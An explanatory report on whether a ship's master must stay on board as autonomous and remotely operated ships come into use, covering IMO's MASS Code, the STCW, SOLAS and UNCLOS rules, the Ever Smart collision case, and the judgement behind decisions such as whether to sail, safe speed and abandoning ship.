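# Whether a ship's master must stay on board during the transition to autonomous shipping, and what professional judgement the role requires

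## What a ship's master does, and what the transition to autonomy changes

The master of a merchant ship, commonly called the captain, commands the ship and is responsible for its safe operation. Masters have always sailed with their ships, largely because they could not command them from anywhere else. Software can now navigate some ships for part of a voyage, and people in control centres ashore can operate others over a data link. This raises the question of whether a qualified master must still be on board during the transition to autonomous shipping.

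The rules offer no ready answer because the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, wrote its safety conventions for ships with people on them. The preamble to IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, says that existing instruments assume at least a minimum crew on board, and that autonomous and remote operation will require "some adjustment to the accepted norms" on what that crew does by hand. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) dates the start of the work to 2018, when three IMO committees began to examine how their rules could accommodate such ships. The committees later compiled the problems they had in common, and IMO's *Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*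 lists the role and responsibilities of the master first.

When IMO (2026) announced the Code, it noted that there were still few ships without any crew but that trials were increasing. The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even from ashore, but under the Code must still be on board whenever anyone else is.

### The master and the officer of the watch

The International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW) governs seafarers' qualifications. It defines a master as "the person having command of a ship", a definition repeated in IMO's *The Manila Amendments*, the 2010 revision of the treaty. This definition does not require the master to be on board. *International Law of the Shipmaster*, a legal treatise, describes the master more fully as someone under contract who "lives on a vessel and manages it" and holds a licence from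 a national authority. It treats "captain" as a social title. Until recently, there was little reason to ask whether a master could command a ship without living on board, because the two went together.

A ship at sea runs around the clock, and its officers take turns in charge of the bridge, so masters do not spend their days steering. The officer on duty is called the officer of the watch. IMO's *Adoption of the Seafarers' Training, Certification and Watchkeeping Code* places the master at the "management level" of responsibility, which includes ensuring that others perform their functions properly, and the officer of the watch at the "operational level".

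The Australian Maritime Safety Authority's *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), a reprint of the relevant part of the STCW Code, sets out how the master and the officer of the watch divide the work. Before departure, the master ensures that there is a planned route to the first port of call. The master also decides whether the watch is strong enough, weighing visibility, traffic, the state of the bridge equipment and each officer's experience. During the watch, the officer navigates the ship as the master's representative and complies with the international collision regulations (COLREG). The officer may not leave the bridge until a relief arrives, and the bridge may never be left empty. No such rule applies to the master, who on most days is within call but may be asleep or doing paperwork elsewhere on the ship.

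The officer must call the master immediately in ten situations:

- fog or other restricted visibility, whether present or expected;
- traffic, or the movements of another ship, that cause concern;
- difficulty in holding the course;
- land, a navigation mark or a depth reading that fails to appear when expected;
- land, a mark or a change of depth that appears when nobody expected it;
- a breakdown of the engines, steering gear or essential navigation equipment;
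- a radio fault;
- heavy weather, if there is any doubt about damage;
- ice, a derelict or any other hazard to navigation;
- any other emergency, or any doubt at all.

Some of these are plain facts, such as an engine failure. Others depend on whether the officer feels uneasy. For traffic, officers rely heavily on the closest point of approach, the smallest distance that will separate two ships if both hold their present course and speed. The distance they should treat as too close varies with the ship, the sea room and the master's standing orders, which every relieving officer has to know before taking the watch. The last item on the list covers whatever the others miss, but only if someone on the bridge is capable of doubt.

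The officer must still act after calling the master, including by turning the ship if it needs to turn immediately. The Australian Maritime Safety Authority reproduces the rule that the officer stays responsible after the master arrives on the bridge, until the master specifically takes over and both of them understand that this has happened. A pilot's presence does not relieve the master or the officer of their duties.

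Seafarers therefore already have a well-practised way of handing over control, using explicit words while both people are in the same room. It depends on an officer awake on the bridge to notice trouble and a master a short walk away. Autonomous and remote operation can remove either or both.

### What makes a ship autonomous

A maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, is a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree". IMO considers whether autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that people on board would otherwise do. Automation alone does not make a ship a MASS, since conventional ships have had autopilots for decades. A MASS may well carry a crew, and IMO's MASS Code is meant to cover its autonomous functions even while people on board handle the rest. The Code is for cargo ships and took effect on 1 July 2026, but it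 is not yet mandatory.

Some of the crew's work can move to a remote operations centre, and some to software. A remote operations centre is a location away from the ship where people operate some or all of its functions. One centre may handle several ships, though it should hold a separate certificate for each. An autonomous navigation system is software that can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. IMO divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. A ship might leave one of these tasks to software and the other three to people.

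Every MASS should have an operational envelope that sets out these "specified conditions". The envelope documents what the ship can do and its limits, covering the area of operation, the weather, the traffic, the data connection and the division of tasks between people and machines. One example of a limit in the Code is a cap on the number of ships within six nautical miles.

When the ship cannot stay inside its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined and risk-assessed in advance. Suppose a small cargo ship may navigate autonomously only when visibility is two miles or more. One of its cameras fails, but the radar and the other cameras still cover the surrounding sea. This is a degraded state under the Code, and the voyage continues. Then fog reduces visibility to half a mile. The ship is now outside its envelope and has to fall back, which might mean slowing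 down and holding position until a person takes over. It should notify the crew and the remote operators as it does so. If the engine then fails and the ship starts to drift, a contingency plan has to replace the fallback state. IMO reserves the term "unsafe state" for a ship that is outside its envelope and in no fallback state, or that is exceeding its capabilities in a way that could directly cause an accident.

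Several of the master's traditional tasks survive in this scheme in altered form. The navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. It should alert the master if circumstances call for a departure from the plan, and the master should have access to the ship's alerts at all times. These alerts serve the same purpose as the traditional call to the bridge, but software may now make the call. Software can report that a measured value has crossed a limit, but it is much less clear whether it can replace an officer who calls the master only because they are uneasy, as the STCW list relies on officers to do.

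IMO used to describe such ships with a scale. For the review of its rules that began in 2018 it distinguished four degrees of autonomy:

- **Degree one:** seafarers on board operate the ship with automated processes and decision support. Some operations may run unsupervised at times, with the crew ready to take control.
- **Degree two:** people at another location control the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
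- **Degree three:** people at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
- **Degree four:** the ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The scale worked as a checklist. The terms of reference in IMO's *Report of the MASS Working Group* (2021) called for information on all the degrees for every safety instrument that autonomous ships were likely to affect. The scale fits real voyages less well, because on a single voyage a ship might avoid traffic autonomously in open water, come under remote control near the coast and rely on its crew to moor. It is also vague about whether the master is on board, because a degree-two ship has seafarers on board but the master need not be one of them.

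The 2026 Code instead describes modes of operation for each function. For each phase of the voyage, the ship's record should show which functions are autonomous or remote, who or what performs them, who supervises, and whether the supervisor is on board or ashore. Under this approach, whether an autonomous ship needs a master on board has to be asked of particular functions in particular waters, rather than of the ship as a whole.

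### Three meanings of "transition period"

People who say that a master should stay on board "during the transition" may mean during the trials of one ship, the years before there are binding international rules, or the whole period in which ships with and without crews share the sea.

One kind of transition is a single ship's trials, which end with final approval. A MASS goes through design, preliminary approval, testing and final approval before it enters normal operation. During testing it may already sail under provisional certificates, which the Administration (the maritime authority of the ship's flag state) issues for a set period and area. The Administration may issue them before the full-scale test of the ship if the individual systems have passed their own tests and it has accepted any simulation results, but simulation should not replace the full-scale test. For this stage IMO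 also expects extra layers of protection, "such as different modes of operation from the ones of the final design". The Code does not specify those modes, but an obvious candidate is to put a crew, including a master, on a ship that its owner eventually wants to run without a crew.

IMO wants evidence from ships in operation before it makes the Code binding. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that the committee agreed in May 2026 to establish an experience-building phase, but that its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work. The committee invited proposals for its next session, MSC 112, and left that session to draw up a framework, a reporting template, specifications for a data repository and precise requests to IMO's other bodies. According to the invitation, IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*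 (2026), the session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December there is no agreed framework.

In the road map attached to the May report, IMO plans to collect data, analyse it and draft the mandatory code in three parallel workstreams, with periodic summaries of the data. It aims to adopt the code by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The road map also includes a check on whether the code is mature enough, with the option of moving the date. IMO may well need that option, as it reports that several delegations called the timeline unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group accepted that 2032 was ambitious, but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

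How much the experience-building phase shows about the master's role will depend on what ships have to report. Some delegations asked in May for a careful look at the roles and responsibilities of the master and the remote operations centre. *IMO's Autonomous Ship Code Experience-Building Phase (EBP)* (Shahbakhsh, 2026), an article for the industry association Shipping Australia, goes further and proposes that each report state where the master was, who had control and whether control was shared, transferred or unclear. It also calls for data on near misses and failed handovers, and warns that evidence drawn mainly from promotional trials in controlled conditions would create false confidence. IMO has not adopted the proposal. Without something like it, regulators could reach 2030 with plenty of data on how the technology performed but very little on whether it mattered that the master was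 aboard.

Mixed traffic will be the longest part of the transition, and it has no timetable. Merchant ships commonly trade for twenty years or more, so conventional ships built today will still be at sea well after 2032, when the mandatory code is due. During that time, officers on conventional ships will meet ships with nobody on board. IMO wants all ships to coexist safely and gives a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) no privilege over a conventional ship. The collision regulations apply to both, and a MASS must give way wherever a conventional ship in its place would.

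## What the rules say about where the master must be

The MASS Code lets the master work ashore only while nobody is on board, but the Code is voluntary. The binding treaties predate remote command of ships, and lawyers disagree about whether they require the master to be on board.

### The master's place in the MASS Code

The Code covers the master's responsibility in two chapters (IMO, 2026). Under paragraph 8.7.3, in the chapter on operations, there should be "a human master responsible for a MASS, regardless of the mode ...", who should have the means to intervene when necessary. An owner therefore cannot name software as the master or argue that a self-navigating ship does not need one.

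The chapter on crewing adds six rules, in paragraphs 14.2.1.10 to 14.2.1.15:

- The master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times, whatever the mode of operation.
- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre.
- The master should be on the ship in person whenever it carries "crew or persons".
- Several masters may be responsible for the same ship in the course of one voyage.
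- Only one of them should be responsible at any given time.
- When command passes to a remote operations centre, within one or between two, the incoming master should have enough time to understand the situation and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre before taking responsibility.

The master must therefore be on board if anyone else is, regardless of the quality of the navigation system, the waters or the cargo. The master of a small coaster carrying a single engineer must be on board, while the master of a loaded oil tanker with nobody aboard may be ashore. IMO says the rule's purpose is the safety of "personnel and operations". The safety of personnel explains the rule well, since people on a ship in trouble need someone in authority beside them, but the safety of operations explains it less well, because a tanker with nobody aboard can also run aground.

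The rule requires the master to be on the ship but not necessarily on the bridge, so a master who is asleep in a cabin while remote operators keep the watch complies with it.

### Applying the rule to four ships

If an owner moves the navigational watch of a coastal cargo ship to a remote operations centre but keeps four people on board to look after the engine and the cargo, the master must be on the ship with them. Under the Code, remote operators may keep the watch from the centre or share it with the crew, as long as the lines of authority are clear. An officer of the watch who is ashore would then have to call a master who is at sea, which reverses the customary arrangement. The ship's minimum safe manning document, which lists the crew the flag state requires, should show whether the holder of each post works on board or remotely, so an inspector could check where the master is supposed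 to be.

The rule also affects how much an owner saves by cutting crew. An owner who cuts a crew from twelve to three must still employ a master at sea, and can move that post ashore only by removing everyone else. Going from three people to none therefore saves more than one would expect from the number of posts removed.

The rule is more awkward to apply to technicians. Suppose two of them board an otherwise uncrewed ship at anchor to replace a radar. They are not crew, and the Code defines people on board for maintenance as "third parties", as it does pilots. But the rule covers "crew or persons", which includes technicians. On its plain wording, a master should go out to the ship with them, and should also be on board whenever a harbour pilot boards.

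The provision for several masters makes this workable. A master could board with the technicians, take over command from the remote master and hand it back when the work is done. Oddly, the paragraph on handover time covers only command passing to a centre, within a centre or between two centres. For a handover from the centre to the ship, the company has to rely on more general provisions. IMO wants no loss of control during a transfer, a clear indication at both ends of where control lies, and ample time and information for whoever takes over.

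A flag state might prefer a narrower reading, in which "persons" means people who sail with the ship. Masters of conventional ships routinely go ashore in port and leave an officer in charge, so a stricter rule for a two-hour repair at the quay would be strange. Some of the Code's precautions would also matter most on a ship where technicians work alone. For example, anyone who boards should receive fire safety instructions, and the ship should have safeguards that stop remote operators from starting machinery while someone is servicing it. But the text contains no exception for short visits, so a company that relied on one would want its flag state's agreement in writing.

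With nobody on board, the master may command from the centre. When an emergency alarm sounds, designated people, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. The master remains responsible "at all times" but cannot be awake at all times, which leaves the company with two options. One master can keep responsibility for the whole voyage and take calls when off duty, as masters do at sea. Alternatively, masters can relieve one another at the end of each shift. A conventional ship usually keeps the same master for weeks or months, whereas a ship under shift command could have three in a day, each of whom must know it thoroughly before taking over. (The Code limits each ship to one master at a time, but it does not expressly limit each master to one ship.)

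The flag state's Administration can still require people to be on board. Remote operators should not take on any task that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre, or that the Administration has decided must be done on board. If the Administration reserves even one continuous task for a person on the ship, someone will be on board, so the master must be there too.

The rules are hardest to apply when an uncrewed ship rescues people from a life raft. Under chapter 21 of the Code, the rescue equipment should be safe for survivors to use without a crew. IMO also wants the ship to be able to accommodate them safely until they reach a place of safety, and to give them information and a means of communicating with the remote operations centre. These arrangements make sense only if the master may still be at the centre. But with survivors on board, the master should be physically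 present on the ship, which nobody can arrange in mid-ocean.

The structure of the Code makes the conflict worse. The rule on presence is in Part II, whose principles apply in all cases. The rescue chapter is in Part III, and a flag state may agree to waive chapters in that part, depending on the ship's functions. If Part II prevailed, a ship would depart from the Code by saving lives, which IMO cannot have intended. The presence rule appears in a list of principles for deciding how many crew and remote operators a ship needs, so it is more sensible to read it as governing the voyage the company plans and to leave unplanned emergencies to the rescue chapter. The company could still send a master by boat or helicopter once the ship came within reach.

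Binding law supports this reading. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires masters to go to the aid of people in distress when their ship is in a position to help, and a voluntary code cannot release anyone from that duty. But SOLAS excuses ships that are unable to help, and rescuers worry that owners of uncrewed ships will use the excuse. In June 2025, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee decided that uncrewed ships should be capable of assisting people in distress, according to a report by the classification society DNV on the news site Marine Link. The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF) took part in the drafting, but its *IMO Maritime Safety Committee convenes for 110th session at IMO Headquarters* records a continuing concern that some member states might regard a ship without crew as having little or no ability to carry out rescues. The adopted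 text does little to remove that concern, since it calls for a plan that enables the master to assist "when obligated to do so".

### How far the Code reaches

IMO wrote "should" in these provisions, where a binding code would use "shall". In resolution MSC.595(111), the committee adopted the Code and invited governments to give effect to it. If a flag state enacted the whole text, the rule on the master's presence would bind its ships. The state could instead enact everything except that rule without breaching any treaty obligation that the Code itself creates.

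The Code applies to cargo ships covered by chapter I of SOLAS, generally those of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. For smaller vessels, IMO asks governments to apply it "as far as practicable". The Code does not cover passenger ships, so the operator of a ferry with an autonomous navigation system cannot cite it to justify having the master ashore.

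Even a cargo ship comes under the Code only when its Administration considers that compliance with other instruments is impracticable or insufficient. A ship with a conventional crew that switches on a new navigation system in open water, and still meets every existing requirement, may never need the Code. Many ships will acquire automation piece by piece in this way during the transition. The master stays on board those ships for the same reasons as before, and the Code's rule on presence adds no further requirement.

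IMO also urges governments to help compliant ships operate, but it lets each country take additional safety measures within its jurisdiction. A port state that wants a master on board every ship entering its harbour could present that as one such measure.

### Whether the law of the sea requires a master on board

Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires a flag state to ensure that each ship is "in the charge of a master and officers who possess ...". It also requires the crew's qualifications and numbers to be appropriate for the ship's type, size, machinery and equipment.

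On a functional reading, these words describe a job, so a person ashore who gives the orders, receives the alerts and bears the responsibility has charge of the ship. The neighbouring subparagraph supports this reading because it requires each ship to have suitable charts and navigational equipment "on board", while the words about the master contain no such phrase. The reference to the ship's machinery and equipment also suggests that the right number of crew can change with technology, perhaps to zero.

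On a literal reading, a ship in the charge of a master, officers and crew has people on board. Nobody in 1982 would have thought it necessary to add that the master had to be on board, so the omission is weak evidence that the master may be elsewhere. Article 94 also obliges the flag state to exercise jurisdiction over the master of each of its ships. This is harder when the master works in an office in another country, under that country's police, courts and labour law, than when the master is on a ship flying the state's flag.

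IMO's member states effectively took the functional side when they adopted the Code. Its preamble requires autonomous ships to conform to UNCLOS, and its crewing chapter allows a master at a remote operations centre. These provisions are consistent only if article 94 permits a master ashore. The states' position carries some legal weight because article 94 requires flag states to conform to generally accepted international regulations, procedures and practices, and states usually agree on these at IMO. But the Code is voluntary and only a few months old, so it is not yet generally accepted practice.

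IMO records that in May 2026 one state insisted on consistency with UNCLOS, particularly on the responsibilities of the flag state and the master, and reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters. It did not argue that the master must be on board. The treatise *International Law of the Shipmaster* is closer to the literal view, since it defines the master as someone who lives on the vessel.

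Friedman (2026), a scholar of the law of the sea, analyses the draft Code in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* and looks for tensions with UNCLOS on other points. One example is pollution, which UNCLOS defines as something humans cause. A spill caused by software alone might not fit that definition, and Friedman suggests that keeping a human element in the Code might help. A master who is always responsible, whether on the ship or ashore, provides that element.

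Each flag state also decides whom its own statutes recognise as a master. In a 2017 questionnaire on unmanned ships, the Comité Maritime International, a federation of national maritime law associations, asked its members whether the master under their national law could be the chief remote controller ashore, the person who programs an autonomous ship in advance, or someone designated only on paper. Their answers varied. The answer depends largely on how a statute defines the role. The United Kingdom's Merchant Shipping Act 1995, for example, defines a master as anyone, other than a pilot, who has "command or charge of a ship", and does not mention where that person is.

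A company is likely to encounter this disagreement first at a foreign port. A coastal state may not impose its own crewing rules on foreign ships in innocent passage through its territorial sea unless those rules give effect to generally accepted international standards. It has much more freedom to set conditions for entry to its ports. A flag state that reads article 94 functionally can register a ship with a remote master, but it cannot make other countries let the ship into their ports.

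### The training convention and the manning rules

The STCW Convention applies to seafarers "serving on board" seagoing ships. Read literally, that excludes a master who works in an office. Marine Link reported that, while the Code was still in draft, the joint working group on autonomous ships from IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees agreed that STCW applies to any seafarers on board a MASS but not to operators and masters at a remote operations centre. The group wanted the Code to cover training and certification for remote operators and masters, using STCW's requirements as the basis.

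This literal reading leaves a remote master outside the treaty that guarantees a master's competence, but it does not require the master to return to the ship. To fill the gap in coverage, the Code recommends that remote operators at every level of responsibility should be qualified to at least the STCW standard and have additional training in remote operation. A flag state may also accept experience in a centre as equivalent to sea service when someone renews a certificate, so a remote master could stay certified for years without going to sea.

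STCW is far more explicit about the officer of the watch, who must be physically present on the bridge or in "a directly associated location" such as the chartroom. Lawyers can draw opposite conclusions from this rule when a ship is uncrewed. They can argue that the rule binds only seafarers on board, so an uncrewed ship has nobody who could break it. They can also argue that every ship needs a watch and every watch needs an officer on the bridge, so an uncrewed ship is always in breach.

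IMO tried to resolve the difference by reading the treaty's words broadly. Under paragraph 14.1.3 of the Code, an Administration may treat a remote operations centre as a location directly associated with the bridge. This stretches the phrase a long way, since a chartroom is a few steps from the bridge and a centre may be on another continent. IMO reports that one delegation objected, arguing that the paragraph should not change binding watchkeeping requirements and that nobody yet had enough experience of remote operations centres to decide whether one could count as part of the bridge. The working group still kept the paragraph.

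STCW lets a flag state authorise trials of automated systems for a limited period, provided that they are at least as safe as the ordinary arrangements. This helps a ship still being tested more than one in normal service.

SOLAS is looser. Regulation V/14 obliges governments to ensure that their ships are "sufficiently and efficiently manned" for the safety of life at sea, and it requires a minimum safe manning document for each ship. It sets no minimum number of crew and does not specify where the master must be. Regulation V/34-1 protects the master's professional judgement against interference by the owner, but it does not specify the master's location either.

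On a literal reading, an empty ship is not manned. But the adopted Code calls for sufficient "onboard crew and/or remote operators", rather than a minimum number of personnel on board, and provides for the centre to have a separate manning document for each ship it operates. Friedman understood the draft Code to require a minimum number on board, and partly for that reason doubted that a function could ever be completely autonomous in practice. Software can decide on a course alteration by itself while a human remains able to overrule it and answerable for the result, so a code that defines autonomous functions and then demands human oversight of them is less contradictory than Friedman suggests.

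Taken together, the treaties do not clearly require the master to be on board, and the functional reading is more persuasive for the master. Their firmest requirement for physical presence applies to the officer of the watch. The Code fits poorly with this because it advises against having the master ashore when anyone is on board, even though a ship with a qualified officer on the bridge and its master ashore would be fairly easy to reconcile with STCW. A ship with nobody on board satisfies the Code but is the hardest to reconcile with the text of STCW.

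### How negotiators arrived at the rule

The meaning of "master" was an open question from early on. *Report of ISWG MASS 1* (2019), by the delegation of the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), a global federation of unions, lists the word among the terms that needed clarification when IMO reviewed its existing rules. Three years later IMO set up a joint working group to deal with such shared problems. IMO's *Joint MSC-LEG-FAL Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* describes the group's first session, held remotely from 7 to 9 September 2022. The group began a table of preferred options on the role, responsibilities and competencies of the master and crew, and on the meaning of "remote operator". It called the table a living document and asked for a seminar on legal issues, including UNCLOS.

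At that time IMO expected to adopt the voluntary Code in the second half of 2024 and to bring a mandatory one into force on 1 January 2028. Adoption of the voluntary Code has since slipped by almost two years, and entry into force of the mandatory one by four.

The joint group agreed on the main elements of the present rules at its second session, in April 2023. There should always be a human master with the means to intervene, but the master might not need to be on board, depending on the ship's technology and whether there were people on it. The adopted Code keeps only the condition about people on board. Dropping the technology condition made the rule easier to apply, since an inspector can count the people on a ship far more easily than judge its software. Under the present wording, however, the master of a crewed ship must stay on board no matter how good its software becomes.

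The provisions on people were settled last. In his closing address to the June 2025 session, *Maritime Safety Committee (MSC 110)*, IMO Secretary-General Dominguez (2025) reported that one of the twenty-five chapters, on the human element, was still unfinished. A working group met from 29 September to 3 October 2025 and completed it, except for the link between remote operators and STCW. The committee resolved that point in May 2026 by keeping the two flexible paragraphs that let a flag state apply STCW standards to the centre and treat it as associated with the bridge.

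IMO agreed to address training, certification and watchkeeping in three steps: high-level provisions in the voluntary Code, then guidance during the experience-building phase, and finally mandatory standards. Until those standards apply, two flag states can set different requirements for remote masters while both follow the Code.

The working group had also discussed whether to regulate how masters delegate their tasks and duties, but in May 2026 the committee decided that separate provisions were unnecessary "at this stage". Ordinary delegation continues, since officers of the watch have always acted as the master's representatives. But the Code gives no basis for treating a deputy's presence on board as the master's. If a company sends technicians to an uncrewed ship, no provision lets the senior technician stand in for a master ashore. The Code is also unclear about what a remote master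 must do personally. For instance, the navigation system should not change the voyage plan without the master's approval, but the Code does not specify whether the colleague on duty can give that approval while the master sleeps.

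## What professional judgement consists of

International law protects the master's "professional judgement" but does not define it. SOLAS Regulation V/34-1, as reproduced on the website Ship Inspection, forbids the owner, the charterer, the operating company "or any other person" from preventing or restricting any decision that the master judges necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment.

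The test is the master's own professional opinion. If the master wants to wait out a gale, the ship waits, even if the owner thinks it could cope. Purely commercial choices fall outside the regulation, so the owner still decides which cargoes to carry and where. *The Merchant Shipping (Master's Discretion) Regulations 1997* (UK Department of the Environment, Transport and the Regions, 1997) put an earlier version of the rule, which covered safe navigation, into British law and left the powers of pilots and harbour masters intact.

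The words "any other person" matter more on an autonomous ship than on a conventional one. They cover a contractor that runs a remote operations centre, and arguably a supplier whose software locks the master out. Similarly, in the MASS Code, IMO wants the means of overriding an autonomous navigation system to be simple, independent of that system and immediate in effect.

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which governs how shipping companies manage safety, requires each company to state in its procedures that the master has overriding authority to make decisions about safety and pollution and may ask the company for help. A ferry company's *Job Description Master* (2025) calls the master "the ultimate authority on board the ship", but also the owner's direct representative, who must protect the owner's interests. Because the master's authority over safety and pollution is overriding,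 these come before the owner's interests when they conflict. Under the MASS Code, companies should maintain the master's overriding authority in their procedures for autonomous and remote operation.

### Rule 2 and good seamanship

The collision regulations also rely on judgement. Under the first paragraph of Rule 2, the owner, master and crew are responsible for omitting a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen" or the particular situation, even if they obey the other rules. Sailors usually call this standard good seamanship. The second paragraph allows a ship to depart from the rules only when special circumstances make this necessary "to avoid immediate danger".

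The UK Supreme Court has rejected the view, held by some mariners and lawyers, that good seamanship is an alternative to the rules. *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited (Appellant) v Nautical Challenge Ltd (Respondent)* (2021), a summary of the court's first collision case, explains why. On a February night in 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving Jebel Ali through a narrow channel while the tanker Alexandra 1 waited outside for a pilot. The ships collided just outside the channel. Their crews could have seen each other's ships for about 23 minutes beforehand. Throughout that time the compass direction from each ship to the other barely changed, a classic sign that two ships will collide if neither acts.

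When two power-driven ships are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep clear. In this case, that was the tanker. Its owners argued that the rule did not apply and that good seamanship could fill the gap. Two lower courts agreed that the rule did not apply, but the Supreme Court held that it did, because both ships are safer if they know which of them must keep clear than if each does something seamanlike but unpredictable. *The Supreme Court overturns earlier judgments*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, quotes the court's view that complying with the rules is itself a first principle of good seamanship.

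This ruling strengthens the case for automation, because if good seamanship mostly means following known rules early and visibly, software can do a large part of it. Having a master on board also did not prevent the collision. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment, Ever Smart's master told the owners afterwards that he had seen a light but had not realised that the ship lay across his path. When the High Court reapportioned liability in 2022, it still put 70% of the blame on Ever Smart. EGA Legal's *Nautical Challenge Ltd v Evergreen Marine (UK) Ltd [2022] EWHC 206* reports that the judge called the lack of a lookout a "gross" fault.

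The case also gave an unusually concrete description of good seamanship. The Court of Appeal asked its nautical assessors, experienced mariners who advise the judges, what a prudent officer would do in a similar encounter. They listed keeping a sharp lookout, tracking the other ship by radar, asking the pilot and port control about the other ship's intentions, making early radio contact and being ready to change speed. Most of these steps gather information, and a person ashore with good equipment could take nearly all of them. But the shipping lawyer Philip Roche warns that what counts as good seafaring behaviour depends on the facts of each encounter.

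### Seven decisions that call for judgement

A master's judgement covers much more than avoiding collisions. The decisions below differ in what they require, and a master ashore could make some of them far more easily than others.

| Decision | Information it needs | Can it be written as a rule? | Can it be made from shore? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to sail | Forecast, loading, condition of the ship, rest and health of the crew | Minimum standards can; a combination of small problems cannot | Yes, after a reliable inspection |
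| Approving or changing the voyage plan | Charts, depths, weather, traffic, places of shelter | Mostly | Yes |
| Safe speed | Visibility, traffic, stopping distance, depth, sea state | The factors can; the right speed often cannot | Yes, with good sensors and a good data link |
| Departing from a collision rule | Movements and likely intentions of other ships, sea room, own ship's handling | Only for situations that someone foresaw | Only if there is enough time |
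| Answering a distress call | Position, other rescuers, own ship's abilities, danger to those on board | The duty can; the exceptions depend on judgement | Yes, though it is harder to direct the rescue |
| Refusing commercial pressure | The company's wishes and the risk of meeting them | The ban on pressure can; the refusal cannot | Yes, but the company may be closer |
| Abandoning ship | Fire, flooding, stability, sea state, lifeboats, condition of the people | Only in part | Poorly |

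**Whether to sail.** Limits on loading, stability and crew numbers are easy to check one by one. The decision is difficult when a ship narrowly passes every check, for example when the forecast is barely acceptable, the crew has just repaired a pump and nobody has slept well. A remote master may have better figures than many masters at sea, because IMO wants an autonomous ship to assess its stability continuously and warn of predictable failures. But someone walking the deck may notice a hatch cover that does not close properly. A remote master learns of it only if a sensor or another person reports it.

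**The voyage plan** is the easiest of the seven to move ashore, because the charts and forecasts are the same there and the master usually has hours to study them. Software can check every leg for depth and forbidden areas. It is harder to write a rule for choosing between a short route with no shelter and a longer one with several harbours, because the choice depends on how much the master trusts the engine and the forecast.

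Rule 6 of the collision regulations lists what to consider when setting a safe speed but gives no figure. A program can compare the ship's stopping distance with the range at which its sensors detect a small boat, but someone must still judge how likely an unlit boat is to be there. A safe speed also depends on what the crew know. In the Ever Smart case, the trial judge found that the container ship's speed was excessive directly because of its poor lookout.

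SOLAS requires masters to help people in distress at sea. Masters who cannot help, or who consider it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log. The rule largely leaves it to the master to decide what is unreasonable. Someone ashore can weigh the distance and the other ships nearby, and then order the change of course. It is much harder to judge through cameras whether exhausted people can climb the ship's side in a heavy swell.

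The law can forbid commercial pressure on a master, but the master still has to refuse it. A remote master may work in the same building as the managers who want the cargo delivered, and the company could wait for the next shift and ask a more agreeable master. The MASS Code also lets a separate company run the remote operations centre under its own safety management system, so some of the pressure could come from a contractor that wants to keep a client. But masters at sea already receive pressure by telephone and email, and a master ashore has colleagues to consult. Regulation V/34-1 gives both the same protection on paper, but whether they are equally protected in practice will depend on who can replace a master and for what reasons.

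**Abandoning ship.** Leaving too late can trap people in a sinking ship, while leaving too early puts them in lifeboats in bad weather when the ship might have stayed afloat. Sensors can show which compartments are flooding, but they are less likely to show that an injured sailor cannot manage a ladder. IMO lists "support for abandonment" among the decisions that remote operators should be able to take. Since the master should be on board whenever anyone else is, the sensible reading is that remote operators provide information and call for help while the master gives the order. If nobody is on board, the decision is when to stop trying to save the ship and how to protect others from it.

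### An encounter in which two rules conflict

The collision regulations have a gap that matters when departing from a rule, because they define encounters between two ships. Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* that a third ship can create conflicting duties, and that the regulations do not specify which should yield.

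Suppose a small cargo ship is heading north at 10 knots in clear weather, with a shoal close to port. A ferry making 16 knots is overtaking it, somewhat behind and to starboard. A tanker heading west is approaching from starboard, and its compass bearing is not changing. The cargo ship must hold its course and speed for the ferry, but it must keep out of the tanker's way.

If the ship holds its course and speed, it will probably hit the tanker. A turn to starboard, the usual way to pass behind a crossing ship, would take it across the ferry's bow. A turn to port would put it on the shoal. The remaining choice is to slow down and let the tanker cross ahead. This departs from the literal duty to hold speed, but the ferry is on a parallel track and should have room to pass.

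Before slowing, the master needs to know whether the ferry is on a parallel track or almost directly behind, how slowly the ship can go and still be steered, and whether the current will push it towards the shoal. The ferry also has to give way to the tanker. It might turn to starboard and leave the cargo ship more room, or slow down and stay alongside. A radio call could settle which it will do, if someone answers and the two crews understand each other.

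In the Ever Smart judgment, the UK Supreme Court explained that a ship's duty to keep its course and speed must take account of its other duties under the rules, which may include avoiding a third ship. The reason for any change of course or speed has to be reasonably apparent to the ship that is giving way. If the ferry's officers can see the tanker, the cargo ship can probably slow down for it without breaching its duty to the ferry. If the cargo ship blocks their view of the tanker, they may not understand why it is slowing. The master therefore has to consider what the ferry's officers can see, as well as where the ferry is.

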